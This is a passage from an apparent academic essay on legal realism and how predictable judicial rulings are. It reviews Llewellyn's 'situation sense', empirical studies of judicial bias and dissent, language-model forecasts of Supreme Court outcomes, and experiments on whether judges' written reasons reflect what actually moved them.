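His two banking examples are harder still to reconcile. In 1921 a New York court enforced an oral agreement to transfer twenty thousand pounds, although a statute required such agreements to be in writing. Llewellyn approved, because bankers customarily made these deals by word of mouth. Two years later, the same court considered a trustee who had stolen from two estates and used money from one to cover a payment due from the other. The court refused to hold the bank responsible, since the account was labelled only "special"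 and banking practice gave no reason to watch it. But Llewellyn, who was a banking lawyer, thought the court should have overridden the practice, because banks are well placed to monitor accounts and can insure against the losses. Both views are defensible, but a judge could not learn from either case whether to follow commercial custom or correct it.

Several judges therefore suspected that situation sense was just a judge's own values. Henry Friendly observed that what one judge regards as sense, another often considers nonsense. Charles Clark, writing with David Trubek, objected that talk of law already present in the facts could make judges feel less responsible for their own choices. Rohan thinks Clark was probably right but overstated the case, and adds that few judges would expect situation sense to make their four-to-three votes unanimous.

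Rohan also found a conflict in the book. Llewellyn urges judges to find the sense of the situation, but he also teaches advocates to frame the issue so that the court can see it only their way. In most appeals, at least one side will be trying to pass off a false version of the situation. If that side can succeed, the ruling depends partly on which side has the better lawyer.

These objections weaken situation sense more as a guide to the right answer than as a means of prediction. If all the judges on a court share the same values, a lawyer who knows those values can predict their rulings, whether or not the values are sensible. Friendly's remark matters for prediction because it suggests that judges often don't share the same values. Llewellyn would reply that judges agree far more than the famous cases suggest, and he looked for evidence in the law reports.

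### What Llewellyn's samples can show

Llewellyn read ordinary cases in the order courts had published them, to avoid relying on celebrated ones. He took current decisions from fifteen states, choosing three states from each of five regions. In each state he read until he found four cases in which the court openly used situation sense to test or shape a rule. The number of cases he had to read indicated how common the practice was. He judged the results striking and conclusive in eleven states, and weaker in Indiana, Missouri and Kansas. Only Alabama was inconsistent with his thesis.

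This is better evidence than a collection of favourite cases, and it makes it hard to claim that American courts merely deduced results from rules. It is much weaker evidence that lawyers can predict rulings. Llewellyn kept reading until he found four examples, so almost every state was bound to supply some, and he decided for himself what counted as an example. Becht defended the method, arguing that statistics would either need too many categories to be useful or lump together cases that differ in important ways, but he granted that the method depended on Llewellyn's own evaluations.

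In the Illinois sample mentioned earlier, 39 of the 54 uses of precedent (72 per cent) were simple citations. With so few observations, the true share in such opinions could easily be anywhere from about 60 to 80 per cent, even if the sample was random. The count also doesn't show that the precedents determined the rulings, because a judge who has already chosen a result can accurately cite a convenient case.

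Julius Cohen identified the most serious gap in Llewellyn's argument. Llewellyn chose decisions that seemed sensible to him and expected competent readers to see why, usually without explaining which values were at stake. Anyone who didn't could be told he lacked "horse-sense". Llewellyn also already knew how every case had ended. Cohen asked how many lawyers would have foreseen the outcome of *Palsgraf*, a famous New York case on how far liability for carelessness extends. He proposed asking lawyers to forecast rulings in advance and comparing their forecasts with the results. Llewellyn could not take up the suggestion, because he died while *Llewellyn's The Common Law Tradition* (1962), the symposium that included Cohen's critique, was in press.

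### Does training curb political bias?

Half a century later, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested a different part of Llewellyn's theory, the idea that legal training gives judges a shared way of seeing cases. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, they compared this situation sense to the skill of chess players, who recognize promising positions from long experience. They asked whether situation sense keeps judges focused on the relevant facts when a case touches on politics.

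They recruited 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the American public. (The article elsewhere gives 225 lawyers and 250 students, but only the figures used here add up to its stated total of 1,554.) Everyone answered four questions about values, two measuring how hierarchical or egalitarian they were and two measuring how individualist or communitarian.

The participants imagined that they were judges and ruled on two ambiguous statutes. One made it an offence to leave "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 large reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were helping migrants who were crossing illegally, and the other half read that they were building a fence to keep migrants out. Who the water was for has no bearing on whether the containers are debris.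 But if political sympathies influenced the rulings, hierarchical individualists should have been more likely to rule against the aid workers, and egalitarian communitarians more likely to rule against the fence builders.

The other problem involved a police officer who leaked confidential information and said he did not know this was illegal. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" broke the rule, and participants had to decide whether his ignorance was a defence. In one version, he had warned a family planning centre that offered abortion services about an applicant from an anti-abortion group. In the other, he had warned a religious centre that counselled against abortion about an applicant from a pro-choice group.

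Members of the public divided according to their values, though the effect was modest in the second problem. Kahan and colleagues report that 52 per cent of egalitarian individualists and 53 per cent of hierarchical communitarians found a violation when the officer had helped the centre offering abortion services. When he had helped the anti-abortion centre, the two groups diverged, and the figure among egalitarian individualists rose to 60 per cent. The law students showed only slightly less bias than the public. The judges' and lawyers' rulings did not vary with their values.

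The judges were as divided as the public over climate change and the legalization of marijuana. Whatever protected their reasoning from political feeling seems to have worked only when they were reasoning about law.

The design also helps to isolate the cause of the difference between judges and the public. The judges answered individually, without colleagues to restrain them. All participants had fixed facts and a clearly phrased issue, so those two steadying factors can't account for the difference. The remaining explanation is something about the judges themselves, most obviously their training and experience, though the students' results suggest that a semester or two is not enough. But people don't become judges at random, and those who do may have been better at ignoring irrelevant facts before they studied law.

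Two problems are also a small basis for conclusions about judges in general. Most of the judges were volunteers from professional conferences, and their rulings affected no one. A judge facing re-election might find it harder to rule for the aid workers.

The more important limit is that Kahan and colleagues deliberately varied facts that should have made no legal difference. They accept that law often requires judges to draw on their values, for example in deciding what counts as an unreasonable search, and they do not regard the resulting disagreements as bias. By their standard, Kennedy's individualist and altruist judges could both be reasoning properly when they disagree about the lawnmower contract, even though the injured buyer's result would depend on which of them heard her case.

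## How predictable are appellate rulings, and is it law that makes them so?

Llewellyn thought that about eight in ten appeals had a foregone conclusion. If he was right, judges who hear the same appeal should nearly always vote the same way, and in the federal courts of appeals they do. These courts normally decide cases in panels of three, and a judge who disagrees may publish a dissent. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, Epstein, Landes and Posner divided the number of dissents in each regional circuit by the number of appeals it decided on the merits. From 1990 to 2006 the rate averaged about 2.8 per cent, ranging from 1.1 per cent in the Eleventh Circuit to 4.8 per cent in the Sixth.

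Some of those appeals ended without an opinion, and judges rarely record a dissent from an unpublished decision, which in most courts nobody can cite as a precedent. Published opinions tend to deal with harder cases, but in a random sample of 1,025 of them from 1989 to 1991, only 80, or 7.8 per cent, drew a dissent. At the Supreme Court, by contrast, at least one justice dissents in about 60 per cent of cases.

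### Disagreement without dissent

Epstein and colleagues argue that judges often disagree without dissenting, which would weaken the support these figures give Llewellyn. A dissent takes time to write and makes work for the majority, who have to answer it. In the sample of published opinions, majority opinions were about 1,380 words longer when there was a dissent, after controlling for factors such as the circuit's caseload and whether the panel reversed. Colleagues may resent the extra work, and the dissenter will have to sit with them again.

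The dissenter gets little in return. Judges in the same circuit never cited 72 of the 80 dissents. A dissent raises the chance that the Supreme Court will take the case, but only from 1.7 to 9.0 per cent.

Across the circuits, a 10 per cent heavier caseload per judge went with about 7 per cent fewer dissents. This suggests that judges do not dissent every time they disagree, but it is not conclusive, because a busy circuit may also have more routine appeals on which nobody disagrees. More direct evidence comes from the Supreme Court, where the justices vote in private before anyone writes an opinion. In 36.6 per cent of cases from the 1969 to 1985 terms, at least one justice switched sides between that vote and publication. When Justice White started in the minority, he moved to the majority 22.5 per cent of the time, but he made the opposite move only 3.3 per cent of the time. Some of his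 moves may have been honest changes of mind, but persuasion alone would not obviously produce such a lopsided pattern.

Epstein and colleagues use an imaginary circuit to show how much disagreement a low dissent rate can hide. Presidents of one party appointed five of its judges, and presidents of the other appointed seven. A judge who sits with two appointees of the other party disagrees with them 40 per cent of the time, but dissents in only a quarter of those cases. The public would then see a dissent in about 8 appeals out of 100, roughly the rate in the real sample, although the judges disagreed in about 32. Because the one-in-four figure is an assumption, the example shows that a dissent rate of 8 per cent is compatible with a good deal of disagreement, but not that the real number is 32.

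### The party of the appointing president

A better test is whether replacing the judges would change the result. Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, both former chief judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, argued that it usually would not. They conceded that politics influences the Supreme Court, but thought the law controls most decisions in the courts of appeals. Researchers can test this because the courts assign judges to panels more or less at random. Over many cases, panels with different members receive a similar mix of appeals, so a lasting difference in their rulings must come from the judges.

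Early researchers studied cases in which they expected politics to matter. In 2004, Cass Sunstein and colleagues examined about 5,000 published cases on controversial subjects such as affirmative action and sex discrimination. Judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents voted differently in many of these areas, but not all. Sunstein and colleagues thought the difference would be much smaller in less political fields, where professional discipline and legal consensus might remove it.

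Alma Cohen (2024), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, found that panels with more Democratic appointees favoured the weaker side more often in all six categories of case she examined, in both published and unpublished decisions. She assembled about 650,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020 (670,000 in the body of the article), including the unpublished ones that earlier researchers had mostly ignored. In more than four fifths of them, one side looked weaker, such as a criminal defendant, prisoner or immigrant against the government, or an individual against a company. She counted a ruling as favouring the weaker side if that side appealed and won at least part of what it wanted, or if the stronger side appealed and got nothing.

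The odds of a ruling for the weaker side were 55 per cent higher with a panel of three Democratic appointees than with a panel of three Republican ones. If the Republican panel would rule for the weaker side in 10 per cent of appeals, the odds are 1 to 9. Raising those odds by 55 per cent gives 1.55 to 9, a probability of about 15 per cent. In this illustration, the most extreme change of panel produces a net change of about 5 appeals in 100. That matters a great deal to a prisoner whose appeal is among the five, but both panels could still decide most appeals the same way. Cohen herself says that legal rules, precedents and the lower court's findings of fact probably influence rulings substantially.

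Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026), in *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?*, used a database of every published opinion of the courts of appeals from 1892 to 2025. A language model classified each result as liberal or conservative under fixed rules. For example, a ruling for a criminal defendant always counted as liberal. The party of the appointing president made little difference until the mid-twentieth century. A partisan gap opened in the 1970s, and in the 2020s the share of conservative results differed by more than 20 percentage points between all-Republican and all-Democratic panels. In about 32,000 cases from 2017 to 2025, each additional Republican appointee on a panel raised that share by about seven points.

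An effect of that size is hard to dismiss, but it is less useful for prediction than it might seem. By these estimates, about 46 per cent of results are conservative when all three judges are Democratic appointees, 53 per cent with one Republican appointee, 62 per cent with two and 68 per cent with three. A lawyer who knows nothing about the panel should guess a conservative result. Knowing who appointed the judges would change her guess only if all three were Democratic appointees, and that guess would be right about 54 per cent of the time. To do much better, she would have to know something about the case.

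A party effect also doesn't mean that judges ignore the law. Democratic appointees may read prisoners' rights more broadly because they think the precedents support that reading better. Cohen also found that in civil cases between apparently equal parties, panels with more Democratic appointees were less inclined to defer to the trial court, which could reflect a disagreement about an appellate court's job. The party effect is still a problem for formalists, because if a panel's party makeup changes the ruling in an appeal, either the law leaves that appeal open or judges make mistakes that follow party lines.

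### Hard cases or mistakes?

In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, the legal scholar Joshua Fischman distinguishes three possible criticisms of the courts: inconsistency between judges, indeterminacy in the law, and judicial error. Researchers can't observe indeterminacy or error directly, because people disagree about what the law requires. But they can observe how often judges rule each way, and this limits how much indeterminacy and error there can be. The argument assumes only that reasonable judges should not disagree in an easy case.

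Suppose two judges decide asylum claims that the court assigns to them at random. One grants 60 per cent and the other 20 per cent. If both had decided all the claims, they would have disagreed in at least 40 per cent of them, since no arrangement of their rulings makes the gap any smaller. Each of those disagreements either arose in a hard case or involved a clear error by one of the judges in an easy one. Therefore

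share of hard cases + first judge's clear errors + second judge's clear errors ≥ 40 per cent,

where the errors are also shares of all the claims. If neither judge ever makes a clear error, at least 40 per cent of the claims are hard. If each makes one in 10 per cent of the claims, at least 20 per cent are hard. Someone who insists that every claim is easy has to accept that the two judges' error rates add up to at least 40 per cent. The figures cannot tell us which of these descriptions is true, but they rule out the comfortable one in which nearly all the cases are easy and the judges nearly always get them right.

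This reasoning leads to different conclusions about different courts. Judges of the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, disagree so widely about asylum appeals that many of the appeals must be hard, or many of the rulings clearly wrong, or both. The D.C. Circuit's voting record in labour and environmental cases is easier to reconcile with the view that most cases are easy. A single figure for all appeals, such as Llewellyn's eight in ten, may therefore hide large differences between fields of law.

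The method is better at detecting hard cases than at ruling them out. Two judges who both sympathize with asylum seekers will agree in many hard cases, and their agreement would look just as it would if they were following a clear rule. For the same reason, the low dissent rates could not prove Llewellyn's estimate, even if judges always dissented when they disagreed.

### The disputes that never reach a court of appeal

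People settle or abandon most clear cases long before an appellate judge could see them. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein proposed an explanation that applies to the buyer injured by the lawnmower. Suppose she claims $100,000, and going to judgment would cost each side another $10,000. If she puts her chance of winning at 65 per cent, she expects to end up with $55,000 after costs, and will accept any settlement above that. If the company puts her chance at 55 per cent, it expects to lose $65,000 including costs, and will pay anything up to that. They can settle for $60,000 and both be better off.

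The two sides will litigate only if her estimate of her chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher than the company's, because settling would save them a combined fifth of the claim in costs. That seldom happens when the law is clear. If any competent lawyer would put her chance between 90 and 100 per cent, the two estimates can't be more than 10 points apart. When the law is doubtful, her lawyer may say 65 per cent and the company's lawyer 40, so they go to court. Priest and Klein concluded that litigated cases should be close to even bets, whatever the underlying law is.

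Suppose the legislature amended the park statute to say that bicycles are vehicles. Cyclists would stop appealing, and the next appeals would be about electric scooters, or about somebody who carried a bicycle through the park. The judges might be just as divided over these appeals as they were over the old ones, so a critic who looked only at appeals would miss that the law had become clearer.

The filter works badly when appellants have little to lose. Criminal appeals and prisoners' cases make up nearly half of Alma Cohen's collection, and somebody serving ten years may sensibly pursue an appeal with a 2 per cent chance of success. Courts of appeals therefore see many hopeless cases, which probably account for some of their unanimity. That is consistent with Llewellyn's estimate, but unanimity in hopeless cases is weak evidence of how far the law settles disputes that divide competent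 lawyers.

The Supreme Court chooses its own cases, which adds another layer of selection, and Solum objected for this reason to treating its docket as a sample of the law in general. Researchers have done most of their forecasting on this court's decisions.

### Forecasting the Supreme Court

Julius Cohen had proposed that lawyers forecast rulings so that somebody could check the results. Theodore Ruger and three colleagues did this for the Supreme Court term that began in October 2002. They recruited 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers and asked each to predict only cases in their field. They also built a statistical model that used six facts about each case: the circuit it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner, the type of respondent, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner made a constitutional claim. The model did not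 have access to the briefs or the precedents.

The model predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly, against 59 per cent for the experts. The experts' figure rose to 66 per cent when the researchers used the majority prediction of the experts on each case. The model and the experts were about equally accurate on the votes of individual justices, at 67 to 68 per cent.

This result supports the realists less than it seems to, even though the formula contained almost no law and did better than people who knew the law. A forecaster can score well at the Supreme Court while knowing very little, because the justices tend to take cases they think the lower court got wrong, and so they usually reverse. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, calculated that in the term beginning in October 2024, always predicting "reverse" would have been right for about 65 per cent of votes and 73 per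 cent of cases. When Stiglitz rebuilt the 2002 model in a slightly simplified form for that term, it got 72 per cent of cases right, one percentage point worse than always predicting reversal.

Stiglitz also trained a language model on the votes of the 2010 to 2023 terms and the lower-court decisions, briefs and oral arguments in those cases. The model then predicted the 2024 term from the same three kinds of material, without commentary or news reports. It predicted 74 per cent of votes and 82 per cent of cases correctly. For comparison, Stiglitz gives the scores of FantasySCOTUS, a website that pools predictions from members of the public, who can read commentary and wait until just before the decision.

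Comparing the language model with guessing reversal every time shows how much of its 82 per cent is skill. In 100 cases like those in the 2024 term, always guessing reversal would get 73 right and 27 wrong. The model would get 82 right and 18 wrong, which is a third fewer errors. The last column of the table gives this reduction for each forecaster.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right | Share of the 27 errors removed |
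|---|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% | none |
| 2002 model, rebuilt | 68% | 72% | none (one error added) |
| FantasySCOTUS | 81% | 76% | 11% |
| Stiglitz's language model | 74% | 82% | 33% |

Removing a third of the errors is a real achievement, but a more modest one than 82 per cent accuracy suggests. The term had fewer than sixty cases, so the language model beat the constant guess by about five cases and the public by about three. With so few cases, its long-run accuracy could easily be anywhere between 70 and 90 per cent. It was weakest on votes to affirm, missing about four in ten of them. A forecaster who always guesses reversal gets all of those votes wrong.

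Other evidence suggests that the result is not a fluke. Stiglitz cites work by Amit Haim and colleagues, who simply prompted several general-purpose language models to forecast the previous term's cases. The models got between 76 and 82 per cent right. Stiglitz's own system is built on Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024. Much stronger models now exist, so later systems may well do better.

For a client, the probabilities may be more useful than the score. When Stiglitz's model gave a 70 per cent chance that a justice would vote to reverse, the justice did so roughly 70 per cent of the time, and overall its forecasts differed from the actual rates by about 6 points on average. Llewellyn wanted an appeal to be at least a good business risk, and a client needs a reliable probability to judge that risk, even if the probability is close to 50 per cent.

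### Knowing the judge or knowing the law

Stiglitz suggests that these forecasts can also measure how well law guides people. Criminal procedure cases were hard for the model to predict, which might mean that judges use their discretion in them. It predicted cases about judicial power easily, perhaps because those rulings follow regular patterns. Stiglitz notes other possible explanations, such as differences in which cases people litigate.

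The model did best on the cases the Court decided in June, at the end of the term, getting 90 per cent right. June is when the Court usually issues its most controversial decisions. Stiglitz's explanation is that these cases tend to divide the justices along ideological and other familiar lines, which the model easily picks up. Few people would say the law is clearest in cases that divide the Court by ideology, so predictability here comes at least partly from knowing the justices, as it did for the lawyers in Frank's story who worked from a list of Chicago judges.

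The model learned similar patterns from the oral arguments. In Stiglitz's example, Justice Thomas, who says little himself, tends to vote to reverse when Justice Sotomayor is critical of the side defending the lower court's ruling. That pattern helps predict his vote, but it is not a legal reason, and no opinion would mention it.

So a good forecast can support either side of the old dispute, depending on what the forecaster had to know. Suppose lawyers read the park statute and the precedents, without knowing which judges will sit, and correctly predict the rulings in 95 of 100 appeals by cyclists convicted of riding through the park. That would support the formalist, or at least Llewellyn's claim that craft makes rulings regular. Suppose instead that they do no better than chance until they learn the judges' names, and then get 95 right. The law was the same in both forecasts, so the improvement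 came from knowing the judges, which would support Frank.

Neither result would be quite conclusive. Lawyers who predicted well without knowing the judges' names might still be relying on their knowledge of the judges' shared outlook, as Singer said of easy cases. And knowing a judge can include knowing how she reads statutes. If she always follows the dictionary, a lawyer who predicts a conviction on that basis is relying on both a fact about her and a legitimate legal reason.

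Stiglitz trained one version of the model with oral arguments and one without, and found that the arguments greatly improved predictions for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor but hardly improved them for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. A version trained without the justices' names would test more directly how much the law contributes. It would also be closer to the position of ordinary people, such as the cyclist at the park gate, who can look up the statute but have to decide what to do before they know which three judges would hear their appeal.

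## Do judges' written reasons mention what moved them?

A lawyer can learn which way a court leans by studying its past votes, but she cannot rerun a real appeal with one fact changed to see whether the ruling changes. Experimenters can do this with invented cases, as Kahan and colleagues did. Suppose experimenters sent the cyclist's appeal to a hundred judges, telling a random half that she was on her way to a shift at a hospice and the other half that she had sworn at the park keeper. If the first group acquitted far more often, the added facts would almost certainly have changed some of the rulings, and the experimenters could then read the judges' reasons to see whether any mentioned the hospice or the swearing.

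### One appeal and two generals

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, ran an experiment of this kind with 32 US federal judges. The judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real one at the United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, a general, had supplied arms and personnel to an army in Bosnia that he knew was committing atrocities, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting that army's crimes. The only legal question on appeal was whether the help must be "specifically directed" at the crimes or whether any substantial help is enough.

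*Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019), a later study that gave the same case to judges in China, describes the materials. The judges had a statement of agreed facts, a short brief for each side, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one precedent. They ticked a box to affirm or reverse the conviction and then typed brief reasons.

The precedent came in two versions, both weak. One favoured the general by defining aiding and abetting as help specifically directed at a crime, but only in passing. The other rejected that requirement, but it concerned an officer in the same organization as the people who committed the crimes, so a judge could distinguish it. The general was either an unsympathetic Serb called Vuković or a sympathetic Croat called Horvat. They differed in nationality, biography and attitude, none of which matters to the legal question.

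The precedent had no detectable effect on the rulings in the experiment, but judges affirmed one general's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Law professors surveyed about the experiment had predicted that the precedent would affect the rulings more than the general's character would. In their written reasons, the judges never mentioned the general's characteristics. They discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, and according to Liu and colleagues, they often claimed to be following the precedent.

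If we take the 45 points at face value, at least 45 in every 100 such judges would have ruled differently had they been given the other general's case. But we can't tell from the experiment which judges these are. A judge who affirmed Vuković's conviction might have affirmed Horvat's too, for exactly the reasons she wrote. Her silence about the general's character wouldn't be suspicious by itself either, since a judge has no reason to list facts she considers irrelevant. The problem appears only when we compare groups of judges, because their reasons mention the precedent, which has no visible effect on their rulings, and leave out the general's character, which does.

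The experiment also leaves open whether the judges knew what had moved them, because a judge who disliked Vuković would have left that out of her reasons whether or not she was aware of it. Katz, in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, takes the judges' silence to suggest that they did not know, which would fit Hutcheson's claim that a judge loses sight of how she reached her decision.

### The precedent that Chinese judges did not cite

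China's highest court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as grounds for a ruling, apart from a small set of official "Guiding Cases". In surveys, most Chinese judges have said that precedent plays at most a marginal part in their decisions. In 2016, Liu and colleagues gave the general's appeal to 48 Chinese judges. They used the two weak precedents and added a strong one, the tribunal's real decision acquitting the real general, with the names and some of the facts disguised. That case was practically identical to the appeal, so a judge who followed it would have had to acquit.

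| Convictions affirmed | Weak precedents | Strong precedent for the general |
|---|---|---|
| Unsympathetic general | 17 of 19 | 3 of 4 |
| Sympathetic general | 15 of 19 | 1 of 6 |
| Both generals | 32 of 38 (84%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The strong precedent cut the affirmance rate roughly in half, yet only 14 of the 48 judges mentioned any precedent in their reasons. Leaving those 14 out hardly changes the differences between the groups. The judges spent on average nearly three minutes reading the precedent and less than one reading the statute, according to the computer's logs.

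The American judges cited precedents that did not detectably affect their decisions. A precedent did affect the Chinese judges' decisions as a group, but most of them did not cite it. In both countries, the written reasons followed the local convention about what a judge may cite. The contrast is weaker evidence of a difference in national character than it may seem, because the Chinese judges also ignored the weak precedents, affirming 86 per cent of convictions under one and 82 per cent under the other.

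In the table, the strong precedent seems to have helped mainly the sympathetic general. We would expect this if judges follow a precedent more readily when they like the outcome it supports. But only ten judges received the strong precedent, and a single judge deciding differently would noticeably change the pattern.

### Turning sympathy into a legal argument

A judge influenced by something improper still has to write an opinion that other lawyers will accept. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how Chinese judges do this. Their experiments again showed that legally irrelevant facts can sway judges. In one of them, which Katz summarizes, a landlord was late in letting a tenant move in, and judges awarded the tenant more compensation when the case materials described the landlord as having poor moral character.

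Liu and Li then sorted the legal techniques judges used to justify such results. Judges interpreted legal standards and concepts to suit the outcome. They adjusted whether a law applied, found or denied that one event had caused another or that somebody could have foreseen it, and drew different conclusions from the same facts. A judge who disliked the cyclist could do most of this in one short opinion by reading "vehicle" broadly, treating the path beside the park as part of the park, and inferring from the cyclist's speed that she had ignored the sign.

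In an experiment that Katz also describes, Andrew Wistrich and two colleagues tested how judges interpret a single concept. They asked American judges whether pasting a fake visa into a genuine passport counts as forging an identity document. Some judges read that the immigrant had come to hunt down a thief for a drug cartel, and others that he had come to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant. The man's motive influenced the judges' answers. It might matter to his sentence, but it cannot affect whether a passport with a false visa in it is a forgery.

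The reasons that Liu and colleagues reprint from the general's appeal show how broadly a judge can define a legal concept. One judge who was given the unsympathetic general agreed that the law requires specific direction. He then defined it as giving material help while knowing that the other party is committing some specific crime, and found that the general met the requirement. Even the prosecution had accepted that the general did not direct his help at the crimes. Dislike of the general may have played no part in the decision. The judge could have reached the same result by citing the precedent in front of him, which rejected the specific direction requirement, but he did not mention it.

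Unbiased judges use these ordinary tools of legal argument every day, so a reader cannot detect bias by looking for a step that no competent lawyer would take. Liu and Li conclude that a carefully reasoned opinion is not necessarily candid. Their evidence supports this but does not show how often real opinions hide something.

Katz's own experiment suggests that some methods of reading a statute leave less room for sympathy. He gave 339 legal practitioners four short cases. One resembled Kahan's problem about the water containers, but the water was for either hikers or drug smugglers. Sympathy affected the practitioners' answers in two of the four cases, even when their written reasons did not mention the facts that differed. The effect was significantly smaller when Katz told them to follow the text's plain meaning than when he told them to consider policy or the legislature's intent. Katz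 tested whether this was because the text was clearer or made answers more predictable, but neither explained the result.

### Experiments with less tidy results

The general's appeal eventually went to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, also asked these judges to set a prison sentence, and varied an "anchor", a suggested figure that might pull a judge's own figure towards it. Across the seven countries combined, the effect of precedent was barely detectable. Their best estimate put it below the effects of the general's character and of the anchor, and they could rule out an effect much larger than either. This strengthens the case that precedent matters less than lawyers suppose, and makes the strong precedent's large effect on ten Chinese judges look less reliable. The judges' reasons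 differed by country, but not between common-law countries and those, like France, that rely on codes.

An experiment with a more ordinary case gave a different result for sympathy. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a suit over a car accident. The case had links to more than one state, so the judges had to work out which state's law applied. They varied the states where the plaintiff sued, the accident happened and the parties lived, as well as which party was sympathetic. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule, that the law of the place of the accident governs. Others had to apply an open-ended standard, that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute governs.

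Sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges, but the evidence that the law affected them was also weak at best. Many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap damages. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a legal blog, Klerman and Spamann add that judges who were supposed to apply the open-ended standard tended to follow the old fixed rule instead, and that judges showed some bias towards plaintiffs under both.

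The missing sympathy effect does not vindicate formalism, because an experiment can detect only the influences it varies. If most judges feel that an injured person should get full compensation, they feel it in every version of the case, so comparing the versions will not reveal it. Oliphant and Llewellyn would have predicted such a shared response to a type of situation. But the judges may also have been applying the law as well as they could and getting a confusing area of it wrong. Holste and Spamann (2025) point out more generally, in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, that when experiments leave much of the variation in rulings unexplained, either law or something else could account for it. Proving that sympathy has some effect therefore does not establish how much effect law has.

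Comparisons between judges and students are not consistent either. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compared 31 US federal judges with 91 students at elite law schools, using the same design for both. Sympathy was strongly associated with the judges' decisions and the law was not, while the reverse was true for the students. Kahan and colleagues had found that political values biased students but not judges. Sympathy and political values are different influences, and a judge who has learned to ignore politics may still respond to a defendant's manner. But anyone who claims that legal training protects people from irrelevant facts now has to specify which kinds of facts they mean.

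### How far is the laboratory from a court?

With about 16 American judges for each general, chance could have produced a good part of the 45-point gap, and the true gap could easily be anywhere from about 15 to 75 points. The Chinese experiment found a 23-point gap in the same direction. If the general's character had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. It is reasonable to believe that the general's character mattered in this case, but how much it mattered is quite uncertain.

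The law was also unfamiliar. Spamann and Klöhn chose an international tribunal so that they could change the precedents without the judges noticing, and only one of the 48 Chinese judges reported any knowledge of international criminal law. Judges with no experience of a field have no trained sense of how its cases should be decided, so sympathy may influence them more. The question was hard even for specialists. The tribunal's appeal judges required specific direction in the real general's case in 2013, then rejected the requirement in another case less than a year later. Sympathy had no visible effect in the car accident case, where the setting was more familiar.

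Several of Llewellyn's steadying factors were missing too. The judges read written briefs but heard no oral argument, had no colleagues to persuade, and knew that nobody would publish their reasons under their names. But lack of time was probably not the main problem in China, where the judges used on average less than half the time available.

These differences are a reason to doubt that sympathy moves real appeals by anything like 45 points, but a much weaker reason to expect real opinions to be more candid. A judge who leaves a general's unpleasant manner out of an anonymous note is unlikely to mention it in a published opinion, where the losing side could use it on appeal.

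### Does writing the reasons change the ruling?

Judges sometimes report that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they picked a result but changed their minds when they couldn't justify it in writing. This could not happen in the general's appeal, because the judges had already ticked the box for their decision when they started typing their reasons.

*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) tested whether the order matters, again with Chinese judges. An earlier version in Liu's dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), gives the details. In the case the judges read, three men on a motorcycle robbed a woman in her car. She chased them to get her money back and knocked them down, and one died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence or manslaughter, and to set a sentence. Half the judges also read that the woman was a government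 official and that the stolen money was a bribe, for which she would be tried separately.

Among judges who decided straight away, those who knew about the bribe gave an average sentence of about two years, against about nine months for those who did not. Other judges first had to write down what might justify each verdict. Their averages were about 11.5 and 7.4 months, so the gap shrank from more than a year to about four months. Making judges wait one minute before deciding had much the same effect, which suggests that writing helps mainly by making people think. Judges who wrote first were also less confident in their decisions, averaging 64 per cent compared with 72.

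Liu then tested whether writing also makes judges ignore relevant facts. In a theft case, some judges read that the defendant had recently been released from prison for an earlier theft, which Chinese law treats as grounds for a longer sentence. The earlier conviction added about a year to the sentence whether or not the judges wrote first. Writing seems to have reduced the influence of the irrelevant fact without reducing that of the relevant one.

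This is encouraging, but the groups were small, and the evidence that writing narrowed the gap in the bribe case was only marginally significant. The judges also had to argue for both verdicts before choosing one, whereas an appellate judge usually writes to defend a result the panel has already agreed on. Some of the benefit may have come from considering the other side.

In another of Liu's experiments, judges ruled differently when they wrote their reasons before deciding. A poor man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle had injured a stranger, and the law required him to pay full compensation, which was more than he could easily afford. Of the judges who decided first, 32 per cent ordered full compensation, compared with 65 per cent of those who wrote their reasons first. Liu counts this as an improvement because more judges followed the law. Someone who thinks the law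 too harsh here could equally say that writing made judges less willing to act on a decent feeling that they found hard to put in legal terms.

*Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four experiments on whether having to give reasons affects people's willingness to depart from a formal rule when it conflicts with fairness. According to Katz's summary on Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making* page, written justification pushes decisions towards the formal rule and away from equity. So having to write reasons can strengthen the law's influence on a ruling. This may be partly because writing favours considerations that are easy to state, which can reduce the influence of both prejudice and an accurate sense of fairness.

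Many judges tell a law clerk the result and have the clerk draft the reasons. In the 2018 article, Liu tested this kind of arrangement and found that delegating the writing reinforced the judges' biases. A judge who has to make the argument herself may discover that it fails, but a clerk whose job is to make it work will give her a competent defence of her first impression.

### A court where a language model drafts the reasons

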